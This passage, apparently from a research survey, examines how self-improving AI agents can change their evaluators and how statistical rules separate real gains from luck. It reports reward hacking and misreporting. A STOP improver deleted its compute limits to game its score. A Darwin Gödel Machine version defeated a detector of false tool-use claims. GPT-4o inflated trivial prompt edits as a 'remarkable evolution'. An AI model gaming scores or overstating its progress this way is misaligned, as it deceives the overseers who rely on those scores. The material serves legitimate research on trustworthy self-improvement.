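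The parts of a laboratory are easier to compare than the whole, which can't be copied and run twice from the same day. For example, an old and a new research agent could each receive the same model, training data, computing budget and time, and an outside group could test the models they produce. This would measure the agents' contribution but not effects on the human researchers, such as whether they choose better projects when experiments are cheaper.

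### A capable model, fixed limits and a large budget

STOP's failure with weaker models is the clearest sign that changing the update procedure requires a sufficiently capable model. The required capability depends on the task, so one result with GPT-3.5 doesn't establish a general threshold. It does mean that an improver tested with one model needs to be retested with another, even if its code is the same.

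The agent also needs write access to the procedure, but not to the limits on the search. In an early version of STOP, Zelikman and colleagues put the computation limits in the seed improver's own prompt. In later rounds, the improver deleted those instructions and tried to game the score. The final version states the limits in the description of the scoring function, which the improver reads but does not rewrite. Hyperagents similarly keeps evaluation and parent selection outside the agent's control, and runs all generated code in a sandbox.

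Judging improvers takes far more computation than judging answers. The bug-fixing agent scores an answer by running a test suite, but to score an improver it has to let the improver work on several agents or programs and then test the results. If an improver needs 20 model calls per task and the evaluation has five tasks, scoring it once takes 100 calls. Scoring ten candidate improvers takes 1,000 calls, and repeating runs to reduce the effect of luck adds more.

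Finding AIDE₄₇ took 47 steps. If it really did need 20 fewer steps than Weco's agent to reach the same level, it would save 20 steps on every later run, and the total saved would pass 47 during the third run. If the difference was noise, later runs would never make up for the steps spent finding it.

### Delayed effects and outdated tests

A change to the improver may have no effect on the agent's next score. The performance tracker in Hyperagents, for example, doesn't review papers or write rewards. It helps only if a later meta agent uses its records to make a better edit. An acceptance test that scores only the next version would show no benefit and might reject the tracker for its overhead. A harmful change can pass such a test for the same reason. If the bug-fixing agent's new diagnosis routine ignores rare failures, the first few versions may do as well as before, and the weakness will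 appear only once most of the remaining failures are rare ones.

Waiting longer does not solve this by itself, because other edits accumulate in the meantime. Someone who finds a problem ten versions later has to work out whether the diagnosis routine or one of the nine edits that followed caused it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) proposes "paired continuations", in which two branches start from the version where the improver changed, one using the old improver and the other using the new one, on equal budgets. It also proposes accounting for total cost separately, since an improver can produce better edits and still not be worth the money.

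Choosing how long to run the branches is difficult. The benefit of a better memory may not appear within two rounds, but running 50 may use more compute than the original search. A general claim also requires more than one starting version, because an improver that is excellent at repairing broken output formats may do little for an agent that already works well.

Pu and colleagues also note that changing the improver can invalidate earlier verification results. Suppose the bug-fixing agent's developers checked 200 of its proposed edits and found that four did harm. That 2% rate describes only the routine that proposed those edits. A new routine might propose larger changes, touch parts of the scaffold that the old one left alone, or make mistakes that the existing checks weren't designed to catch, so the earlier results no longer predict how often its edits will do harm. The developers would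 need to check a new sample of edits each time the agent rewrites the routine.

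## Changing what counts as progress

An agent that rewrites its update procedure still needs a score to show whether the rewrite helped. If the agent can also change how that score is calculated, a higher score may mean that the agent got better, that the scoring got easier, or both.

### A repair, a new aim or a gamed score

When the bug-fixing agent adds a missing test, it repairs its evaluator without changing its aim. Its score may well fall, because the new test catches bad patches that used to pass. One can check such a repair by seeing whether the patches that fail the new test also cause faults when someone uses the software.

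If the agent instead starts to count the maintainability of the patched code as progress, its aim has changed. Someone has to decide that maintainability should count, because no test can show that it should. The old scores can only show how much that decision reduces the number of working repairs.

The agent could also raise its score by deleting a failing test, or by writing a patch that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. This is called score gaming: the aim is the same and nobody has approved a different evaluator, but the score no longer measures the quality of the work. It doesn't require any intent to deceive, because a search that keeps the highest-scoring versions will keep one that games the score if it turns up. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports a case in which the system was given the task of stopping an agent from falsely claiming to have used its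 tools. One version raised its score by defeating the detection method instead of removing the fault.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent that deletes a test is repairing the evaluation or gaming it. Some benchmark tests reject correct solutions, so an agent that deletes a test as faulty might be right. The distinction depends on whether the test was wrong and whether the agent had permission to remove it, neither of which can be determined from the score.

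### Models that grade themselves

In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model writes several responses to a request, then grades each out of five under a different prompt. Training makes the highly graded responses more likely, and the resulting model writes and grades the responses in the next round. The loop does not train the grading directly.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role. As a "meta-judge", the model compares two of its own gradings of the same response and picks the more accurate one. Training then uses the preferred gradings as well as the preferred responses. In the experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven responses to each of 5,000 requests per round and graded each response eleven times. For each request, the meta-judge compared gradings only of the response whose grades varied most, because better grading could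 help most there.

AlpacaEval 2 provided an outside measure. It uses a GPT-4 model to compare responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and corrects for length. These are the win rates:

| Round | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Both methods clearly improved the model. The evidence for the meta-judge is weaker, because only the first two rounds trained the grading. After round three, the meta-rewarded model led by about half a point, and most of its final four-point lead appeared in a round that trained only the responses.

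The judge also had a bias toward long responses. Under the original method, responses grew longer with each round, which is a mild form of score gaming. The researchers fixed this by choosing the shortest of the near-top responses as the good example and the longest of the near-bottom ones as the bad example. The meta-judge also preferred longer gradings, so they had to filter those too. Adding another level of judging had reproduced the bias instead of exposing it, as one might expect when the same weights are used for every role.

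This method changes the evaluator but not the criterion. The five-point grading scale stayed the same throughout, and the meta-judge was instructed to apply it. The paper's suggestion that models could improve "without human supervision" is also slightly overstated, since the model first learned to grade from responses that people had ranked.

### Rubrics that follow the answers

A fixed grading scale can stop being informative as the model improves. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) explains this in terms of what training does, which is to shift probability from some responses to others. If an evaluator gives response i the score Eᵢ and response j the score Eⱼ, moving a small amount of probability from j to i raises the expected score at the rate

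Eᵢ − Eⱼ

Training relies on differences between the responses' scores, so it gets no signal when every response scores the same. A strong model's responses will usually all be clear and helpful, so a rubric that scores clarity and helpfulness no longer separates them.

DynamicRubric therefore writes the rubric after seeing the responses. A generator model reads the request and a set of responses and produces yes/no items, each with a weight from 1 to 5. A second model, the verifier, applies every item to every response. The score is the weighted share of items that a response satisfies. If a rubric has two items, with weights 5 and 3, a response that satisfies only the first scores 5/8. Training alternates between the generator and the model that writes the responses, while the verifier stays frozen.

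Part of the generator's reward favors items that only some of the responses satisfy. If a share v of the responses satisfies an item, the item scores v(1 − v), and this part of the reward is the weighted average of the item scores. Suppose the bug-fixing agent writes four explanations of a fault. All four satisfy "Is it polite?", so that item scores 0. Two satisfy "Does it name the function that causes the fault?", so that item scores 0.25, the maximum.

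This reward doesn't depend on whether a distinction is good or bad. The question "Does it leave out the function that causes the fault?" also earns 0.25, although it reverses the ranking. The method therefore needs a second reward, which is the only part of the reward that links the changing rubric to quality. It uses sets of responses with a known ranking from best to worst. The generator writes its rubric without seeing these responses, and earns more when the rubric's scores put them in the right order.

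With 8-billion-parameter models, DynamicRubric improved open-ended writing more than a 70-billion-parameter reward model or fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model. Generators updated as the model improved also gave better training signals than outdated ones. Tencent uses a model trained this way for all AI answers in WeChat Search, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In live tests against the previous model, people searched more, spent more time and showed more positive behaviour. These are business measures, and the first two are ambiguous evidence of quality because a poor answer can also make people search again.

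Two related methods differ in when they change the rubric and how they keep it reliable. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) saves computation by updating rubrics only where the current ones no longer separate responses, and it also uses a frozen judge. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the rubric generator and the model against each other and claims that this competition can provide a useful signal "even without external supervision". The reversed rubric item is a reason for caution about that claim. Competition can keep producing distinctions between responses, but something else has to determine which side of each distinction is better, even if it is only what the judging model learned in its earlier training.

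### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* applies the same idea to agents that edit their own code. The name refers to a hypothesis in biology that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do. Every version in the system's archive is a workspace that contains agents for the task, evaluators, and a meta-agent that can edit all of them. In the paper-writing experiment, for example, a workspace contains a writer and a reviewer. The search divides into epochs:

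1. Freeze one evaluator for the whole epoch, such as one version of the reviewer.
2. Search as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does, at each step either editing a workspace or testing one of its agents on a single task.
3. At a checkpoint, compare the frozen evaluator with challengers from the archive on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with known answers. For reviewers, these are papers that a conference accepted or rejected.
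4. Install the best challenger only if it beats the current evaluator. A tie changes nothing.
5. After a replacement, erase every result that depended on the old evaluator and begin the next epoch.

The checkpoint comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy. If an evaluator has judged S anchor examples correctly and F incorrectly, its score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which its true accuracy probably exceeds. An evaluator with 9 correct out of 10 gets about 0.64, and one with 80 out of 100 gets about 0.73, so lucky results on a few examples are not enough to win the comparison.

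Erasure prevents the search from mixing two standards. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted nine of writer A's ten papers, and a stricter one then took over and accepted five of writer B's ten. If A's old results stayed on record, A would look far better than B, although the stricter reviewer might accept only four of A's papers. Without erasure, the ranking of versions barely changed after a replacement, so the new evaluator had little influence. Checkpoints come at doubling intervals, which keeps the total rescoring of old versions below about twice the search budget.

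The baseline uses the same kind of search but never changes its evaluators. These are results on held-out tasks for the best agent from each search:

| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluators | Changing evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (28 long coding tasks) | Tests passed | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot (166 coding exercises) | Tests passed | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Paper writing (100 papers) | Accepted by four AI reviewers, on average | 21.8% | 40.5% |
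| Proof writing (20 Olympiad problems) | Average grade out of 7 from three AI graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

Changing evaluators gave better results in every row, but each comparison uses only one search of each kind, and the coding differences are small. The gap is two tasks on DeepSWE (23 tasks, or 82.1%, against 21, or 75.0%) and three tasks on Polyglot.

The changing reviewer may also explain little of the lead on DeepSWE. There, the system added a code reviewer to the benchmark's tests and replaced it 11 times. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, so these reviewers gave the search almost no signal, as the paper acknowledges. The last reviewer was much better. On patches that it and an earlier reviewer both judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, compared with 85% for its predecessors, but also only 47% of the passing ones, compared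 with 89%. However, the search had created its winning coder after only three replacements, long before the last reviewer was in use. A more plausible explanation is that the coder and reviewer share code. Of the accepted edits that changed code, 83% affected parts that both use, so work on the reviewer could have improved the coder too.

### Papers and proofs, where no test exists

A changing evaluator matters more for writing papers, because no benchmark can score a new paper directly. All four reviewers accepted the best co-evolved writer's papers at a higher rate than the baseline writer's. One of the four came from the same search as the writer, but the average acceptance rate still rises from about 26% to 44% without it. At roughly equal search cost, the co-evolved writer reached 38.8% on the full panel, so the longer search accounts for little of the gain. One reviewer accepted 5%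 of the best writer's papers and another accepted 86%, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are included. No human expert judged any of the papers.

A separate test with a smaller model shows how a fixed reviewer can make the writer's score misleading. The writer ended with all 75 of its validation papers accepted, but the reviewer judged 78% of the anchor papers correctly. When reviewers could change, they judged at least 91% correctly, with wide margins of error, while the writers' acceptance scores stayed near 90%.

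A reviewer that judged human papers accurately did not necessarily judge AI papers well. The baseline search's best reviewer got 88% of held-out human papers right, more than any co-evolved reviewer, but it accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. To address this, the Red Queen search collected the AI papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of AI papers, and was 80% accurate on human papers.

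*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* describes this as correcting a bias, and it may be, but nobody established which of the AI papers deserved rejection. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two sets of papers are equally good. If the AI papers were worse, the new reviewer is still too lenient, and if some of the collected papers were sound, the search rewarded the reviewer for rejecting good work. Rewarding rejection therefore built an assumption about paper quality into the evaluator, whereas choosing reviewers by their accuracy on the anchor relied on decisions people had made.

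For proofs, the anchor was a set of human grades. The changing grader wrote its own marking scheme, which first identifies the steps a proof needs and then checks whether the text proves them. The resulting prover had the highest average grade, but one of the three graders had evolved with it. The other two gave it 4.03 out of 7, compared with 3.60 for the baseline and 4.08 for a pipeline designed by hand. It also earned full marks less often than that pipeline (48.3% compared with 55.0%). The test had only 20 problems, so these differences are too small to rank the three provers with confidence.

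### What stays fixed

The agents in this system can edit much of it, but not the anchor examples, the scoring code or the rule for replacing evaluators. The meta-agent sees results only from a training set. A separate validation set determines which versions and evaluators are kept, and the search does not use the final test set.

The anchor also gives the system a modest guarantee. Let Q be an evaluator's true score on the anchor, and suppose every estimate of Q is within η of the truth. Then the evaluator with the highest estimate satisfies

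Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

If estimates are accurate to within 3 points, a replacement can lower the anchor score by at most 6 points. This guarantee covers only the examples in the anchor, so a reviewer could do well on them and still be lenient toward AI papers. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* states that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, while a good one confines them to its own standard, so any gain beyond that standard has to come from an additional objective.

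### Models that decide when they are good enough

Some experiments have no anchor. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools for rewriting their own system prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt. In each round it read the current prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations and judged the results. It could then adopt the draft, which passed to the next round with a handover message, or declare that no further change would help.

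The instructions came in three versions. In "improvement" mode, the model had to create a better version of itself and decide what "better" meant. In "happiness" mode, it had to make itself happier, and in "freedom" mode it had no goal. Each model ran three times in each mode, for a total of 54 runs, most with a limit of 20 rounds.

The models differed greatly in whether and how soon they stopped. Both Claude models stopped in every run, usually within three rounds. GPT-4o stopped in one run of nine, and when Stroganov extended another of its runs to 101 rounds, it was still making changes. How often models stopped also varied with the instructions, from 15 of 18 freedom runs to 9 of 18 happiness runs and 7 of 18 improvement runs.

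Stroganov then tested whether the changes in improvement mode made any difference. For a sample of adopted prompts, the same model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and the new one. The model, running with the old prompt, then judged which answer was better without knowing which was which. It judged each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and a preference counted only if the model chose the same answer both times.

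| Model | Runs in which it stopped | Drafts rejected | New answer better | Old answer better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 43.8% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
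| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 3.6% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o could not reliably detect any effect from its 20 sampled changes, which were spread over nearly 100 rounds. Its notes gave a very different impression. In one, it described a "remarkable evolution" after an edit that mostly swapped adjectives and headings, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced". GPT-5.1's changes more often made its answers worse, apparently because its prompts kept growing and its answers became wordier. In all 631 notes and explanations from improvement mode, no model considered that a difference between two test conversations might be due to chance.

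The Claude models' better results mostly reflect their first prompt, which replaced an empty one. Of their six later changes, two improved results, two worsened them and two made no difference. Across all five models, a first prompt beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons. Stopping early may therefore have been the right decision, but the samples are far too small to show that the Claude models can detect when further changes won't help. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

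### The values that the prompts acquired

Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model. Helpfulness did too, except with GPT-4o, where it appeared in only four of nine runs. Other values were less widely shared. Acknowledging uncertainty usually appeared in runs of the Claude models and GPT-5.1, but in only one run of each of the other three models. A search of all 134 freedom-mode prompts for words about domination, deception, manipulation or seeking power found none.

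The models most likely got these shared values from prior training rather than discovering them by modifying themselves. The values were already in the first prompt of each run. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values directly, with no self-modification, and each model's later prompts resembled its own answers more than those of any other model.

The vocabulary wasn't especially stable either. In 22 of the 54 runs, a later prompt dropped all mention of honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty after an earlier one had included it. One Claude Sonnet run in happiness mode cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Because the model's training still shapes its answers, dropping a word from the prompt doesn't necessarily change the agent's behaviour, and keeping the word "honest" isn't evidence that the agent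 stayed honest.

The clearest change in aim came when the experimenter changed one instruction. In improvement mode, 99% of the prompts mentioned the user. In happiness mode, 31% did, and several models wrote almost entirely about their own state. The new instruction changed the prompts' purpose more than up to 20 rounds of self-modification under the same instruction did.

### The evaluative lock

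When an agent replaces criterion N with a new criterion N′, the change must be approved under some criterion. If that criterion is N, then N′ has authority only because it was approved under N. If it is a different criterion, that criterion needs its own justification. Koch calls this the evaluative lock. A related problem arises in theorems about agents that can alter their own utility function.

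Koch describes three ways criteria can change despite the lock. The environment can shift a criterion without anyone deciding to change it. An agent can commit to an experience that it knows will alter its preferences in unpredictable ways. And a system that can be copied can try a new criterion on the copy, then judge the outcome by the old criterion.

Koch's table of self-modification regimes lists no uncontroversial current example of an artificial system that revises its own criterion. The Red Queen Gödel Machine is a good test of this claim. Its reviewer determines which writers survive, and the system's own search produces the reviewer's replacement. If the reviewer's standard counts as the criterion, the system does revise it, and the revision changes which writers succeed.

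But Koch excludes changes governed by a fixed higher criterion, and the anchor is such a criterion. A new reviewer takes over because it agrees better with the conference decisions, and the system can't stop using those decisions as the standard. Even the reward for rejecting AI papers, which changes the replacement standard from one epoch to the next, follows a formula that the researchers wrote. The system therefore changes its evaluator while people keep control of the criterion. Koch's claim still holds, but partly because it includes the word "uncontroversial", since the example fits one reading of his definition and not the other.

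Stroganov's improvement mode comes closer in one respect, because it had no anchor and each model supplied its own meaning of "better". However, the instruction to improve never changed, and the values in the prompts seem to have come from training. Showing that a model had revised its criterion would require evidence that it came to judge the same pair of answers differently because of something it had written in an earlier round, and the experiment didn't test for that.

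An uncontroversial example would probably need a system that could also revise its anchor, or its rule for replacing evaluators, through its own operation. The same ability would make the system harder to trust.

### Scoring the same versions twice

When an agent changes its evaluator, the scores from before and after the change are on different scales. A simple check is to freeze two versions of the agent, have both attempt the same tasks, and score their saved outputs with both evaluators. A protected reference, meaning an evaluation that the agent can neither edit nor train on, also scores the outputs. For the bug-fixing agent, the reference could be the verdicts of project maintainers who review the patches without knowing which version wrote them.

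Here is an invented example:

| | Version A | Version B | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old evaluator | 60 | 64 | B |
| New evaluator | 75 | 70 | A |
| Protected reference | 58 | 63 | B |

Under the old evaluator, the agent runs as version B and reports a score of 64. It then adopts the new evaluator, which scores A higher than B, so it switches to A and reports 75. The logged score has risen by 11 points, but quality measured by the reference has fallen by 5, from 63 to 58.

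Scoring B with both evaluators explains the 11-point gain. B's score rises from 64 to 70 although B has not changed, so 6 points come from the new evaluator's more lenient scale. The other 5 come from the new evaluator scoring A above B, which contradicts the reference. An agent that kept only its reported scores, 64 and 75, could not separate the two effects.

The old evaluator gives A only 60, which alone could have suggested a problem but not confirmed it. The two evaluators would also disagree if the new one were a genuine repair and the old one were wrong. The reference distinguishes these cases, provided that it covers enough tasks for a 5-point difference to be meaningful.

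The check should use work from the versions under comparison, not just old examples. The lenient reviewer in the Red Queen experiments was accurate on human papers, but its fault appeared only on papers the agents had written.

Developers can't use a reference for the old aim to decide whether a new aim is right. Suppose they wanted the agent to start counting maintainability, and A's patches are easier to maintain. They may then accept the loss of 5 points in working repairs, but they still need to know about it, and a reported gain of 11 points would hide it.

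### When there is no reference

For much of the work people want from agents, such as writing a good paper, no protected reference exists. The judge can still be tested for consistency. If its preference reverses when the two answers swap places, as happened with all 20 of GPT-4o's sampled changes, its judgment doesn't support the claimed improvement. But a consistent judge can still be wrong, so this test can only rule improvements out.

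Scores from evaluators that played no part in the search are stronger evidence of improvement. The co-evolved paper writer did better with reviewers from other systems, which makes it less likely that it had merely learned to suit one reviewer. But all the reviewers may reward the same superficial features, especially if they run on similar models.

People can also review only the cases where the old and new evaluators disagree. If the two rank 180 of 200 pairs of patches the same way, the choice between them depends on the other 20, which an expert may have time to read. The expert's verdicts would serve as a small reference for comparing the evaluators. This review would miss any fault the evaluators share, because the expert would never see the pairs that both ranked wrongly.

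If no expert can judge the work either, results can only be stated relative to a particular evaluator. In the example, A beats B by 5 points under the new evaluator and loses by 4 under the old one. An accurate log would include both differences, a note where the evaluator changed, and a new series starting with B at 70. It would not connect the old evaluator's 64 to the new evaluator's 75.

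## Telling a real improvement from a lucky or overfitted one

Even with a fixed criterion and evaluator, an agent that accepts every higher-scoring change will keep some that scored higher only by luck. The problem grows with the number of changes the agent tries.

### The best of 100 useless changes

Suppose the bug-fixing agent can repair 50% of all the bugs it might meet, and it tries 100 changes that have no effect. It tests each change on 50 bugs. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n tasks is

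√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/50) ≈ 0.07

so a typical score is off by around 7 points. Among 100 independent scores, the highest is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true rate. The best of the useless changes therefore appears to gain about 18 points, and about ten of them appear to gain 10 points or more. A greedy loop that tried the changes in turn, keeping each one that beat the best score so far, would accept three or four of them on average. Its log would show steady progress, although the last version would be no better than the first.

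The 18-point figure holds only if the 100 scores are independent, as they would be if each change were tested on its own random sample of bugs. Agents usually test every candidate on the same bugs. An easy set then raises all the scores, including the current version's, so a candidate can look better only through luck it doesn't share with the others. If half the variance is shared, the best apparent gain falls to about 13 points. If the agent always produced the same result on the same bug, a change with no effect would show no gain.

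### Why reusing a benchmark makes this worse

Using the same tasks in every round creates another problem. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls it adaptive dependence: the agent designs later candidates in response to earlier results, then tests them on the tasks that produced those results. Picking the best of several candidates and repeating the test over many rounds would cause errors even with fresh tasks, but standard corrections can handle both by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. But these corrections assume that nobody used the test data to design the candidates.

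Suppose three of the 50 bugs happen to involve date formats, which are rare in the agent's normal work. A prompt line about dates fixes all three and raises the score by 6 points, so the agent writes more advice about dates. Most of the gain would disappear on a fresh sample, but if every round reuses the same 50 bugs, the gain remains in the score and the agent keeps adapting to a quirk of the sample.

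Held-out tasks, which the search never uses, give a fair estimate of the final agent's performance. They don't stop the loop from accepting useless changes, and the estimate is no longer fair if developers use these tasks to choose between versions. Repeated runs average out the randomness in the agent's execution, but running the same 50 bugs ten times doesn't make them more representative. Limits on reuse, such as telling the search only whether a candidate was accepted, restrict how much it can learn about the test tasks. A fair comparison also needs equal budgets, as Wang and colleagues showed for scaffold changes.

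Reusing validation data often causes less overfitting than the theory allows. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude-based agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets. Agents told only whether each model beat the best so far did as well as agents that saw full scores. A fresh agent could also largely match a model's performance from a description of at most 32 tokens, so good strategies seem to depend on very little information about the validation data. The agents did overfit when they had access to the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs. In that setting, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

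This is reassuring for large benchmarks, but most of these validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. Suppose an agent receives one-bit feedback on 50 models. With 5,000 examples, the theorem that Bertran and colleagues use guarantees that the measured accuracy of the seventh model to set a new best score is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so with 50 tasks it would be 47 points, which is too wide to be useful.

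### A budget for every possible history

Sun and colleagues propose a method called REUSE, which tells the proposer only which candidate, if any, it accepted. The test data can then influence later candidates only through the history of decisions. If the agent tests K candidates per round and has accepted p of them before round t, there are C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ possible histories, where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p successful rounds. REUSE divides a total error allowance α among all of them, so that each comparison gets

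δ = α / [t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

If its assumptions hold, the probability that every accepted change in the run is a real improvement is at least 1 − α.

The required evidence grows quickly. With α = 0.05, eight candidates per round and two earlier acceptances, a comparison in round 10 is allowed a false-positive probability of about two in a billion. On pass/fail tasks, a candidate would need to succeed on about 30 tasks where the current version fails, and never fail where the current version succeeds. That would almost never happen on a 50-task benchmark.

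Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on 2,000 or 10,000 examples from a dataset for classifying forest cover. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. They counted an acceptance as false if the change brought no gain on 50,000 held-out examples. The gains are in percentage points, and the false acceptances are totals over 30 runs:

| Acceptance rule | Final gain, 2,000 examples | False acceptances | Final gain, 10,000 examples | False acceptances |
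|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best candidate | 7.04 | 75 | 7.19 | 71 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.45 | 4 | 7.23 | 3 |
| 5% divided equally among all tests | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 | 0 |

Nearly a fifth of the changes the simplest rule accepted were useless or harmful, but its final classifier was as good as REUSE's. REUSE's advantage here is a trustworthy record of improvements. REUSE's large lead over the equal division at 2,000 examples is also surprising, because after the first acceptance it requires stronger evidence than that rule does. Its more lenient threshold in the first few rounds may explain part of the difference.

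### A test that stays valid after every result

Running an agent is expensive, so it makes sense to stop an evaluation once the answer is clear. An ordinary significance test with a 5% error rate doesn't allow this, because it assumes that the number of tasks was fixed in advance. A loop that checks after every task and stops at the first significant result will accept almost any useless change if it runs long enough. "Anytime-valid" tests keep their error rate however often the loop checks the results.

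ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, applies such a test to changes in an agent's prompt. The rule works as follows:

1. Set the evidence, E, to 1.
2. Run the current version and the candidate on the same task. If both succeed or both fail, go on to the next task.
3. If only the candidate succeeds, multiply E by 1 + λ. If only the current version succeeds, multiply E by 1 − λ.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as E reaches 1/α. If the tasks run out first, reject it.

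As a formula, with w = 1 for a win and w = 0 for a loss, each decisive task changes the evidence by

E ← E × (1 + λ(2w − 1))

ZayxShawn uses λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, so E has to reach 20. Eight wins in a row are enough. With one loss the candidate needs ten wins, and with five losses it needs 16.

E behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets half of it on the candidate each time. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds $1. A gambler with more than a 5% chance of ever reaching $20 could stop there and average more than $1, which fair bets rule out. This is Ville's inequality:

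Pr(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

ZayxShawn tested the rule on small Qwen2.5 models, reusing 40 maths problems to decide which changes to accept and 120 fresh ones to check those decisions. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known, large improvement. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, 30% to 42% of them false, while PACE accepted only the real improvement. When no real improvement was available, greedy acceptance still made 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE averaged less than one. The differences are clear, but they come from prompt edits for one family of small models, with three to five runs per condition.

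PACE can miss smaller gains. When the harmful instruction was milder and removing it could add 18 points, PACE gained 14 on average. Greedy acceptance gained all 18, but 17% of its changes were harmful.

Bet size also determines which improvements PACE can detect. With λ = 0.5, E tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than about 63% of the decisive tasks. A candidate with 60 wins and 40 losses would end with E at about 0.03, even though it is probably better. With λ = 0.2, the same results give an E of about 7.5, which is growing but still short of 20. Smaller bets are better for detecting small gains but require more tasks to confirm large ones.

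### Limiting errors over a whole run

PACE's 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so 100 useless candidates could produce up to five false acceptances on average. The theorem also doesn't cover the effect of reusing the same tasks to design new candidates, which ZayxShawn treats as an empirical question.

The Statistical Gödel Machine limits the error over the whole run. As Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe it, the agent can screen candidates freely on development tasks. It then freezes one candidate, the current version and the scoring rule, and reserves an error allowance before it collects new evidence. One valid allowance for the kth confirmation test is

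αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

With δ = 0.05, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth only 0.045%. However many tests follow, the allowances never add up to more than δ. If each test is valid given everything that happened before it, then

Pr(the run ever accepts a change that is no improvement) ≤ δ

Failed tests use up their allowance too, and restarting the program must not reset the count. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the agent will find an improvement, so an agent that rejected every change would satisfy it.

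Wu and colleagues ran two rounds of this procedure on an image classifier, with 25,000 paired comparisons in each. In the first round, the candidate was right and its parent wrong in 3,941 comparisons, while the reverse was true in 954, so the system accepted the candidate. The system then trained new candidates from the accepted model and selected one that had gained 0.4 points on the development images. In the confirmation test, that candidate had 401 wins and 405 losses, so the system kept the existing model.

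As the allowance shrinks, tests miss more good changes. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, a test with up to 512 observations and a 5% allowance had a 28.7% chance of accepting a particular small improvement. With the smaller allowance for the tenth test, the chance was 4.6%. No test with that allowance and up to 512 observations could have exceeded 14.6%, so a better formula would recover only part of the loss.

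Wu and colleagues also compared whole-run control with a 5% test for each candidate. In their simulated runs, whole-run control accepted slightly fewer good changes and needed more evaluations. Nearly all the additional errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect, not of harmful ones. Whole-run control is therefore easiest to justify where accepting a single bad change would have serious consequences.

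### How many good changes the rules reject

Gao and colleagues compared acceptance rules in an agent that edited its own scaffold for 30 rounds. They used three benchmarks and two models, with 200 validation tasks and 300 held-out tasks for each benchmark. Their own rule, TRUST, doesn't try to prevent every error. It limits the expected share of accepted changes that lose more than a set amount. These are averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model:

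| Acceptance rule | Improving candidates accepted | Accepted changes that were no improvement | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 50.6% | 45.6% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 8.4% | 1.1% | 22.4 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0% | None accepted | 0 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 0.6% | 0% | 2.8 points |
| TRUST | 14.3% | 2.8% | 24.8 points |

PACE rejected more than 90% of improving candidates but finished only about a point behind greedy acceptance. It probably accepted the largest improvements, and the agent could propose something similar again after a rejection. The share of good changes a rule rejects is therefore a poor guide to how much progress it prevents.

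The Hoeffding test prevented nearly all of the Statistical Gödel Machine's progress because it requires large observed gains. On 200 tasks, with the allowance above, the required gain is about 19 points at the first confirmation and 31 points at the thirtieth. Wu and colleagues also describe betting tests and exact paired tests, which can need less evidence, so the result doesn't apply to every version of the method.

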